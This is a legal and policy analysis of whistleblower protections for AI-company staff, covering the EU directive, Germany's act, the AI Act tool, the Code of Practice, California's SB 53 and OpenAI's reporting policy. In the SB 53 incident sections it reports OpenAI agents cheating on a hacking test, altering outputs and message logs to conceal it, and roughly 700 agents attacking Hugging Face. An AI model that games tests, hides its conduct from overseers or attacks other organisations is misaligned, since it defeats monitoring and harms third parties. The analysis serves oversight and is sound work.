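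The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in favour of the act to the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee, which has jurisdiction over the bill. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. In the House, a discussion draft of June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, included its own section against retaliation.

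The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bernie Sanders expects to chair the health and labour committee, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Three of the bill's six original sponsors are Democrats, so it should survive the change of majority better than most. Supporters could also extend a new version to cover reports of state-law violations and protect outside evaluators before the committee takes it up.

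## The European Union's rules on who may receive a report

EU law protects people who report and also sets rules for who receives the report, whereas American law mostly protects people after they report and lets the company choose the recipient. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the whistleblowing directive, requires companies to set up an internal reporting channel and put someone impartial in charge of following up. Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law and may give whistleblowers more protection than the directive requires.

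### What employers have to provide

A private company with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. EU countries can extend this duty to smaller companies after assessing the risks of their work, so a country could require a 40-person start-up with a dangerous model to have one.

The company must let its own workers use the channel, and may also open it to contractors, shareholders, trainees and former staff. The directive protects all of these people from retaliation, and also protects job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. Outside evaluators who test a frontier model under contract would therefore be safer under the directive than under the American AI whistleblower bill, which might not cover them.

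Only the staff authorised to handle reports may learn who made one, unless the reporter explicitly agrees or the law requires disclosure for an official investigation or court case. The rule also covers any information that would let others identify the reporter. This is hard to meet in a small technical team, where an investigator's questions alone may reveal who made the report.

The company has seven days to acknowledge a report and then up to three months to give feedback. If the researcher reported the missing hacking test on 1 March and the company acknowledged it on 8 March, she should receive feedback by 8 June. Feedback means telling her what the company has done or plans to do, and why, so the company can meet the deadline before it finishes its investigation.

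If someone had reported OpenAI's hacking test under these rules on 27 June, the company could have replied on 4 July and given feedback on 4 October without missing a deadline. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, nearly three months before that feedback.

The researcher can go straight to a public authority, without waiting that long or reporting internally at all. She can also go public if the authority fails to act in time, or immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". A deployed model with untested hacking abilities might meet that standard, but she would be taking a considerable risk because a court could later disagree.

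Under the directive, a worker who suffers for reporting has to show only that she made the report and was then harmed at work. The court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had good reasons. Under *Murray*, the American ruling on financial whistleblowers, she would also have to show that her report contributed to that harm. The directive also protects someone who reveals a trade secret, provided she reasonably believed this was necessary to expose the breach, and no employment contract can take these rights away.

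### Recital 56 and the impartial recipient

The directive has few rules on who may receive a report. It requires the company to designate an "impartial person or department" to follow up on reports, but doesn't define "impartial". The same person or department can also receive the reports.

The European Union gives some guidance in recital 56 of the directive's preamble, which helps courts interpret the rules but imposes no duties. The choice of recipient depends on how the company is organised, but the role should ensure "independence and absence of conflict of interest". In smaller entities, an officer with another job can take on the role, such as the chief compliance or human resources officer, an integrity officer, a legal or privacy officer, the chief financial officer, the chief audit executive or a board member.

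The recital is more permissive than the American inspector general's advice for health care, which is that compliance officers should stay out of legal and financial work. Under the recital, the person should be "well placed to report directly to the organisational head", and a finance chief or company lawyer usually is. Access to the top is therefore a reason to let a senior officer hold two jobs, as it is in the American argument for combining posts.

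Someone who receives reports can hold a second job and still be impartial, because most conflicts of interest arise only with particular reports. A finance chief could deal fairly with a report about the skipped test but not with a complaint about the accounts. A head of human resources could deal fairly with either, but not with a claim that she had punished the researcher for speaking up. The company needs to choose a substitute for such cases before a report arrives.

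The legal officer's role is harder to reconcile with these rules, because a lawyer's duty to defend the company can be relevant to almost any serious report. The recital still names legal officers. They may be acceptable if they only pass reports to someone else, but the directive also calls for the designated person to follow up, which includes assessing whether the allegation is true. A privacy officer who is also the company's data protection officer must meet the GDPR's separate test for conflicts of interest.

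The recital doesn't define a "smaller" entity. One plausible reading is a company with 50 to 249 workers, since the directive has special rules for companies of that size. Most well-known frontier developers would be too large. A large developer would probably be right to argue that the binding text requires only impartiality and doesn't forbid anyone from having two jobs, but it would find it hard to explain why it couldn't afford a separate recipient.

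### Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act

Germany put the directive into national law in 2023. Section 15 of its act makes the people who run an internal reporting office independent in that work. They may have other duties, but the employer must make sure these don't lead to conflicts of interest. The employer must also make sure they have the necessary expertise. The section applies to large companies as well as small ones, so a German company doesn't have to determine whether it counts as "smaller".

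The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright thinks a company can put its reporting office inside the compliance department if it keeps the office separate in organisation and staffing. The law firm also says the company must involve its data protection officer in setting up the channel. If that officer then ran the channel, they would be checking their own use of the reporters' data.

If a compliance manager at a German developer had approved the release in the skipped-test example, section 15 would require someone else to handle the researcher's report. The section probably wouldn't stop the manager from running the reporting office if the manager rarely approved releases. The expertise rule may not ensure that anyone in the office understands a hacking test, since a court might expect the office to know only whistleblower law.

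The reporting office's independence is also fragile because the people who run it, unlike German data protection officers, have no special protection against dismissal. A manager whose findings upset the chief executive would have to rely on ordinary employment law or whistleblower protections.

Employees can choose between reporting to the company's office and a public one. According to the *Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen* (2023), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, they should prefer the internal office if it can deal with the problem and they don't fear retaliation. Employers should give staff incentives to report internally first, but may not make external reporting harder.

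### Shared channels in corporate groups

Suppose the developer has its headquarters in California and a German subsidiary with 300 staff. The European Commission and Germany disagree about whether the subsidiary can rely on a hotline run by headquarters.

The European Commission's view is that a central channel isn't enough and that every subsidiary with enough employees to fall under the directive also needs its own, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Germany's act allows a central office and treats the group company that runs it as a third party, much like an outside law firm hired to receive reports. The subsidiary remains responsible for following up and for stopping any violation.

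The Commission's argument has good support in the text of the directive, which lets companies with 50 to 249 workers share resources for receiving and investigating reports. A note by the Council of the European Union (2019) presents this as a way to ease the burden on smaller businesses. If every corporate group could share a channel, the exception would have much less purpose.

Germany can answer that the directive lets any company hire a third party to run its reporting channel, and that under recital 55 a company should be able to receive reports from its subsidiaries' workers. But the directive's examples of third parties are reporting platforms, outside lawyers, auditors, trade unions and employee representatives. Unlike a parent company, these don't normally control the company they work for.

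The disagreement matters less for smaller subsidiaries. Ebner Stolz (2024), an advisory firm, explains that German companies with 50 to 249 staff can set up a joint reporting office, although each company must still stop the violation and give the reporter feedback. A central office for a whole group must also accept reports in each subsidiary's working language.

The practical case for sending reports to headquarters is stronger in AI safety than in most industries, because the people who can read the test records or withdraw the model probably work there. The officer who approved the release probably works there too. A recipient in Germany would have less reason to protect that officer, but might have to ask headquarters for the evidence. A large developer could easily run both channels and let employees choose. OpenAI, for example, adds an appendix for EU staff to its company-wide policy.

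### Which AI concerns the directive covers

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the whistleblowing directive to reports of breaches of the act. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that the directive would cover these reports only from 2 August 2026, and that staff who broke a non-disclosure agreement to make one did not yet have legal protection from retaliation.

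The Commission gave that date before the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the amendments postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. They also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The delay shouldn't affect a report about a frontier developer's general-purpose model, which falls under different duties. But an employee who reports a flaw in a high-risk system may find that the relevant duty doesn't apply yet.

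The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Developers must also report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The missing hacking test could well be a breach of the duty to assess risks. The researcher doesn't need proof, because the directive covers reasonable suspicions. It also covers breaches that are very likely to happen, attempts to conceal breaches, and conduct that is technically legal but defeats the purpose of a rule. Such conduct might include running a hacking test that the developer had deliberately made too easy.

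Her argument about the model that might help someone make a biological weapon would also be stronger under EU rules than under American securities law, because she could say that the developer had failed to reduce a systemic risk.

The directive doesn't cover some safety concerns. A researcher who warns that her company is building more powerful models faster than anyone can learn to control them hasn't described a breach, even if she is right. Breaking a public promise isn't a breach either, unless the promise matches a legal duty. The AI Act also might not cover a model that a developer uses only in its American offices and never offers in Europe, although the incidents of 2026 suggest that such models can do damage well before release.

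National law can leave further gaps. Germany's act, as published in 2023, doesn't mention the AI Act, which the EU adopted the following year. An employee relying on that text would have to fit the report into another category, such as product safety or offences that endanger life or health. A directive generally can't bind a private employer until national law puts it into effect, and it's unclear whether Article 87 could fill that gap on its own. The German act also excludes reports containing information that affects national security or the state's essential security interests, and gives critical infrastructure as an example. A report that an AI agent had broken into a power company's systems might therefore lose protection.

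The directive works through the employment laws of EU countries, so a researcher in San Francisco probably couldn't use it against her American employer, even if the model was on sale in Europe.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, launched its own whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Office launches whistleblower tool to report AI Act breaches*. The tool is for people with a professional connection to a developer, including employees, contractors, shareholders and board members (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

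The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people submit reports in any EU language, anonymously if they prefer, and attach documents. They can then use a secure inbox to follow the report's progress and answer questions without giving a name. This solves a common problem with anonymous tips, which is that investigators can't ask the sender for missing details. Companies that build products on a developer's model have a separate complaints procedure, in which the European Commission requires them to identify themselves.

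Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* pointed out that people who used the tool in its first eight months would be exposed to retaliation, because the legal protection would not begin until August 2026. Until then, anonymity was their main defence.

The tool also doesn't replace national authorities, which enforce other parts of the AI Act. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* notes that the right recipient depends on which body is responsible for the rule in question. An employee may not know which body that is when she reports, but the directive requires a national authority that receives the wrong report to pass it to the right one.

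People who report to an EU body get the same protection from retaliation as those who report to a national authority. But the directive's deadlines for replying bind national authorities, and the right to go public after an authority fails to act depends on those deadlines. If the AI Office took six months to respond, the researcher might not know whether she could lawfully speak to a journalist. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for advanced models recognized this problem in July 2025 and recommended a dedicated AI Office channel with the same response times, options for public disclosure and clarity about trade secrets as national channels. The tool provides the channel and anonymity, but a firm deadline would be needed to settle when she could go public.

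### Four roles in the Code of Practice

That code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The version in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* divides systemic risk management into four responsibilities. A developer is presumed to satisfy this part of the Code if it assigns them as follows, as appropriate to the risks of its models.

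| Responsibility | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Oversight of the whole process | A board committee, or an independent council or board |
| Ownership of the risks, including the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development, and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't also run research or product development |
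| Assurance that the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, who informs the board or independent body |

The division closely resembles the three lines model, with a board above it. The rule on monitoring is the important one here because it bars developers from combining monitoring with research or product work. A head of research, for example, can't also monitor whether research follows the safety framework. Small and medium-sized companies are exempt from this ban and only need to assign monitoring to an executive.

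The officer in the skipped-test example might still pass, because the Code's examples of work that a monitor must avoid include research and product development but not approving releases. A chief risk officer who approves every model could argue that approval is part of monitoring, though this argument would be much weaker under the test for data protection officers.

The Code also doesn't assign anyone to receive employees' reports. Of the four roles, assurance seems best suited to judging the researcher's complaint, because the person in that role neither built the model nor monitored its testing, and informs the board directly. Developers must describe the division of roles in their safety frameworks and notify the AI Office of those frameworks, so the regulator can at least see who holds each role.

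Who receives a report could affect a company's legal deadlines. Signatories promise to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that their model was involved. It's less clear whose knowledge counts. If an engineer's knowledge is enough, a company with a slow internal channel could miss the deadline before any executive has heard of the breach.

The Code treats it as a sign of a "healthy risk culture" not to retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. Unlike the directive, the Code doesn't require them to allege a breach of law, so the researcher with general worries about her company's models would qualify. But its wording concerns information that reaches the authorities, so someone who had told only her manager would need to rely on the directive.

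Other examples of signs of a healthy culture are staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, active use of internal channels, appropriate action on reports, and a yearly reminder of the whistleblower policy. The Code doesn't require a signatory to show all of them. A developer could probably do without the survey if it had other evidence that staff felt able to speak up.

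### Who signed the Code

By September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on roles and retaliation.

Fewer companies have to follow that chapter than appear on the list. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have models advanced enough for the systemic risk rules to apply. The European Commission lets other companies sign the chapter voluntarily, so a small firm's name on the list doesn't mean it has separated research from risk monitoring.

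Meta refused to sign the Code, claiming that it restricts innovation, according to Euronews (2025). The AI Act, including Article 87, still applies to Meta, so its staff in Europe can report breaches with the same legal protection as staff at OpenAI or Google. But Meta hasn't promised to keep its risk monitors out of product development, and can try to show the AI Office that it manages systemic risks in some other way.

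## California's internal channel for frontier developers

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, which Meta refused to sign, it is mandatory. The largest frontier developers must let certain employees report dangers anonymously, and must share those reports with their directors. Each company can choose who runs the reporting channel.

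### Who the law covers

AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates', in the previous calendar year.

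In January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was a large frontier developer, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Developers don't always publish how much computing power they use, so that list may have been incomplete even then, and newer models have probably lengthened it.

SB 53 gives its fullest protection to covered employees, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It doesn't define "responsible". The institute suggests that, read broadly, the term could include anyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) can be a critical safety incident. Read narrowly, it might include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. The institute thinks most people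 whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide.

Other whistleblower rules tend to treat risk staff worse than their colleagues. The SEC generally denies awards to compliance staff, and some courts use the manager rule to deny protection to people who find problems as part of their job. SB 53 instead favors risk staff, which makes sense because they are the most likely to understand what they have found. But other employees find problems too. The on-call staff who examined OpenAI's hacking test in June would probably count as covered employees, but an engineer on a product team who noticed the agents' messages in May might not.

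The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors. That is a large gap, since developers often hire contractors to evaluate models and look for dangerous behaviour. A contractor who works full-time for one developer might persuade a court that they are really an employee.

### What staff can report

A covered employee can report that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules. The rules require a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, and they forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

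A covered employee can also report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no rule. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

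- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Securities law offered little protection to the researcher who believed that a fully tested model could help someone make a biological weapon. SB 53 would protect her if she were a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe the danger was that serious. This part of the law wouldn't protect her if her job had nothing to do with critical safety incidents, even if her evidence was strong.

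Her job matters much less if she reports the skipped hacking test, because section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of law, including SB 53.

| | Covered employee | Other employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a catastrophic risk that breaks no rule | Protected | Not protected by SB 53 | Generally not protected |
| Reports a violation of SB 53 | Protected | Protected by section 1102.5 | Generally not protected |
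| Can use the internal channel | Yes, at a large developer | If the developer allows it | If the developer allows it |

A covered employee can take either kind of report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They don't have to report internally first. But SB 53 doesn't expressly protect employees who go to a journalist, even in an emergency, whereas the EU directive sometimes does.

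### How the channel works

Only large developers have to provide a channel. It must be a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report violations of SB 53 and dangers from catastrophic risks.

An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel correctly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company fired them.

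Employees who report anonymously could easily lose their anonymity. The company must let them withhold their names, but SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid it from trying to identify them. Restricting the channel to covered employees also narrows the list of people who could have made a report. A developer could, with little effort, make anonymity more useful by opening the channel to all its staff.

The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response. If the researcher reported the skipped test on 1 March, she should hear something by 1 April, whereas the EU directive could leave her waiting until June for feedback. To update an anonymous reporter, the company needs something like the secure inbox that the EU's AI Office uses. But SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing the investigation, so the company could tell her every month that it was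 still investigating.

The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The institute considers this especially important because it lets the directors see how well the channel is working. Because the company must share the reports themselves, a summary such as "one procedural matter, resolved" probably wouldn't be enough.

Sharing reports once a quarter can still be slow. A company that shared reports on 28 February and again on 30 June would meet the requirement, but its directors might not see the researcher's report of 1 March for four months. A sensible company would send urgent reports to the board immediately.

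If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person. The exception doesn't forbid the company from sharing it, though, or stop an accused officer from running the investigation. It also applies only if the report accuses the officer or director. If the researcher writes only that "the hacking test is missing", she hasn't accused the officer who approved the release, and that officer is still entitled to see her report.

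### Who may run it

Unlike the EU directive, SB 53 doesn't require whoever follows up on reports to be impartial, so a developer could give the job to its general counsel, its safety lead, a compliance officer or an outside firm.

The Institute for Law & AI worries that employees won't use a channel run by the company's lawyers or by an executive who might be the subject of a report. It wants the law to specify what makes a channel "reasonable". Until then, an employee could argue that a channel isn't reasonable if the accused person controls it. That argument seems good, but relying on it after being fired would be risky.

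The list of protected recipients creates another problem, because a general counsel may not be on it. Inside the company, SB 53 protects a report to someone with authority over the employee, or to another covered employee who can investigate. If the researcher told the general counsel about the skipped test, section 1102.5 would protect her, because it covers reports of violations to any employee with authority to investigate them. But if she reported a lawful release that she thought could help someone make a biological weapon, the company might claim that she had told the wrong person.

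A court might well reject that claim, since SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally, and it would be absurd for a company to choose the recipient and then deny protection to employees who reported to that person. A developer could easily avoid the problem by naming a covered employee as a second recipient. The safety lead is the obvious choice, except when the report concerns a release that the safety lead approved.

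### Notice, proof and remedies

Every frontier developer, large or not, must tell covered employees about their rights. It can keep a notice posted in the workplace, give new staff the same information and remind remote workers periodically. Alternatively, it can send each covered employee a written notice every year and have them acknowledge it. The yearly notice seems better for employees, because the company has to decide who is covered before sending it, and an employee who doesn't receive one has a reason to ask why.

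A developer can't use a contract or policy to stop covered employees from making protected reports. If an employee alleges retaliation, the burden of proof is much the same as under *Murray*. The employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the developer's action against them, and the developer must then prove that it would have taken the same action anyway.

The employee can also ask for a temporary court order, for example to get their job back while the case continues. They need only show reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law, and the judge must consider whether the developer's conduct could discourage other employees from using their rights. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. Such an order could matter a great deal to someone who wants to keep working in AI safety, because a verdict can take years. Sanford Wadler, the general counsel whom Bio-Rad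 fired, waited more than three years for his.

It's less clear how much money an employee could recover. SB 53 mentions lawyers' fees, but Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that it doesn't mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages. The Institute for Law & AI thinks an employee who sued could get damages. SB 53 also leaves other remedies in place, and Luskin notes that California's common law already offers good protection against wrongful dismissal. The part of Wadler's award that survived was based on that common law.

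The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules, and a large developer up to $1 million for breaking the transparency rules. The duty to provide an internal channel is in the whistleblower rules, so a large developer that never created one would seem to face only the smaller fine. It might face the larger one if it had described the channel in its published safety framework, because failing to follow the framework breaks the transparency rules.

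### When the company has to tell the state

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The table applies them to the attack on Hugging Face and to the alleged intrusion into Australian government websites.

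| Kind of incident | Hugging Face | Australian government, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury | No reported death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true | An autonomous cyberattack, but no reported harm on the required scale | Possibly an autonomous cyberattack, but no reported harm on the required scale |
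| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but no reported death or injury | Possible loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | No public evidence that the model deceived OpenAI |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He was probably right about the first three kinds of incident, but deception is harder to rule out.

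OpenAI's agents altered outputs and message logs to hide their cheating. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. It is less clear whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. About 700 agents took part in an attack on another company, and a similar attack on a hospital system or a bank could do far more damage. OpenAI could argue that the agents were hiding their cheating on a test, and that hiding it added little to the danger. Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, so he may not have known how much the agents had concealed.

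The Australian case looks weaker under the current definition. California Department of Justice lawyers refer to attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, but a loss of privacy isn't a bodily injury. Even if a court treated the data as property, the loss would have to exceed $1 billion.

If the 15 days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, a report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. A duty to report could have mattered more in the Australian case. If someone at OpenAI had discovered the access by 30 June, the state would have learned of it by 15 July, ten weeks before the press reported it on 23 September. The public might still not have known, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

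In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That description fits both cases well and doesn't depend on anyone being hurt. The 15-day reporting deadline might still be too long. If OpenAI's discoveries on 27 June had counted as an incident, its report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the attack on Hugging Face.

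SB 53 covers some risks from unreleased models. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing a model, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The more serious gap seems to be how much harm must occur before a company has to report an incident.

### Is the standard too high?

Luskin calls the law's definitions unprecedented and fears that employees with reasonable concerns will keep quiet. She argues that people should be able to report harm to the public even if it hasn't become a critical safety incident.

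This objection is only partly right. The definition of a critical safety incident determines who is a covered employee and what the company must tell the state. A covered employee can report a danger before anyone is hurt. Luskin's list of critical safety incidents also omits deception, the only kind that requires no actual harm. But employees do have to think about how many people could be harmed. A researcher who expects a model to contribute to 40 deaths has no protection under SB 53 unless the company has also broken a rule, and she could hardly be expected to calculate the number.

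The Institute for Law & AI raises the same concern and finds other gaps. The deaths must come from a single incident, so a model that contributed to hundreds of separate deaths might not qualify. A cyberattack that a person directs doesn't count either, no matter how much damage it does, unless the model also evades someone's control. Luskin adds that the law excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which can also be dangerous, and cites nuclear tests in Nevada as an example.

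The institute defends the law by pointing out that an employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" a danger exists, which it considers a standard friendly to whistleblowers. SB 53 also lets any employee report a false statement about a company's safety framework as a violation of law. In the case of the skipped test, this probably helps the researcher more than the protection for catastrophic risks does, because the researcher can point to a missing result instead of predicting a disaster.

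The institute is less confident about what happens after a report. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company's conduct is dangerous but legal, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, so a covered employee might report a danger correctly and find that nobody in government can act.

Governor Gavin Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 was meant to change as threats evolve. But the law requires a yearly review of only its definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." The state doesn't have to reconsider the definitions of "covered employee" or "critical safety incident," which have attracted much of the criticism.

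### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 followed SB 53. People who report internally in New York depend less on an AI-specific law because, according to the Institute for Law & AI, the state's general whistleblower law already protects contractors as well as employees. That law also covers reports of specific and substantial dangers to public health or safety, even when no law has been broken, and a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough. A contract evaluator who warned a developer about a dangerous but lawful release would therefore be better protected in New York than in California.

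Illinois was the first state to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Employees still need an internal channel to report problems they find between audits. But an auditor who could inspect the reports and the company's responses might notice that a safety lead had dismissed complaints about the lead's own decisions, which California's directors have to notice themselves.

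### Enforcement so far

In an early test of SB 53, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke its safety commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI says it complied with the law. In February the attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

California sued OpenAI in November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices, so the state could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support its claim under that law. At the hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

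From 2027, the attorney general must give the legislature and governor a yearly summary of the reports that covered employees make to the state. Companies don't have to publish similar summaries of reports made through their internal channels.

### What a federal law could override

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The Trump administration has been trying to stop states from regulating AI on their own, according to The Next Web. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote that some companies now asking for regulation had been pushing to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

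OpenAI wants states to pass compatible laws that eventually become a national standard. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has called for a federal law with mandatory safety standards and expects one in early 2027. In November some members of Congress were proposing independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Audits wouldn't have to replace California's internal channel, but Congress could combine them with a ban on state AI laws.

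California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then follow that rule instead. The substitution covers only incident reports, so the developer would still have to run the internal channel and respect its employees' rights.

The effect of a complete federal override would depend on what an employee wanted to report. Section 1102.5 also protects reports of federal violations, so the researcher might still be protected if a new federal law required the hacking test. But if Congress overrode SB 53 without passing something like the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a covered employee in California who warned about a lawful but catastrophic risk would lose SB 53's protection.

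## OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy and the October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI already had an internal reporting channel when SB 53 took effect. It published its first policy on the channel in October 2024, after a dispute over what its agreements with staff stopped them from saying.

### The dispute over OpenAI's agreements

The dispute involved two kinds of agreement. People who sign a non-disparagement agreement promise not to criticise the company, even on the basis of public information, while those who sign a confidentiality or non-disclosure agreement promise not to reveal its confidential information. According to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports staff at AI companies, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy after widely discussed concerns about its non-disparagement agreements.

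The June 2024 open letter asking for a right to warn the public was more about secrecy. Its signatories, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that they called OpenAI reckless without giving many details. The complaint was fair, but people bound by confidentiality agreements often can't mention particular tests or decisions, so they have to speak in generalities.

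The letter came after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. They had led its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* noted that OpenAI had announced a Safety and Security Committee a week before the letter, and that the committee included many of the company's own directors. Under OpenAI's current policy, that committee is the highest body a safety concern can go to.

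In August 2024 a US senator wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about non-disclosure agreements that might illegally stop staff from reporting safety concerns to regulators, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. The senator cited whistleblowers' complaints to the SEC, whose rules forbid companies from using such agreements to stop people from reporting to it. The senator also asked OpenAI for records of changes to the agreements and of employees' requests to disclose information.

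The policy OpenAI published that October was three pages long. No other frontier developer had published such a policy, and AIWI credited OpenAI for doing so. AIWI also praised the policy for covering contractors and for offering an anonymous hotline through which OpenAI and the reporter could exchange messages. OpenAI opened the hotline, which it calls the Integrity Line, in April 2024, according to its post about its later policy (OpenAI, 2026).

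AIWI found seven weaknesses that it thought would deter well-informed staff from reporting safety concerns. The first was the conflict of interest in having the Legal team control the process. OpenAI also did not commit to telling people what happened to their reports, and AIWI saw no evidence that the board oversaw the channel. Staff couldn't easily tell what would trigger an independent investigation.

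### What staff can report now

OpenAI (2026) replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one dated 12 January 2026. The new policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Contract evaluators, whom SB 53 generally does not cover, therefore have at least a promise from OpenAI. But OpenAI asks contract staff to take concerns to their own employer first, except in an emergency or when the concern involves OpenAI employees. That employer may not want to upset a large customer.

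The policy defines a safety concern broadly, to include any good-faith concern that OpenAI's models or products could harm customers, other people or society. Unlike SB 53, it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, but it defines good faith as a reasonable belief. An honest but poorly supported suspicion may therefore go unprotected, as it may under SB 53.

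OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes subtle forms, such as isolating someone who raised a concern, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". The exclusion is necessary because otherwise nobody who had reported a problem could receive a bad review. But a manager who wanted to punish the researcher in the skipped-test example would probably describe the punishment as performance management, so the protection depends on the judgment of whoever decides which it was.

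OpenAI says that staff who dislike a decision should first consider whether their colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, in its view, disagreement alone doesn't mean that something has gone wrong. This seems reasonable at a company where researchers argue about safety every day. But someone who wasn't present may not know how much debate took place.

### Two ways of handling a report

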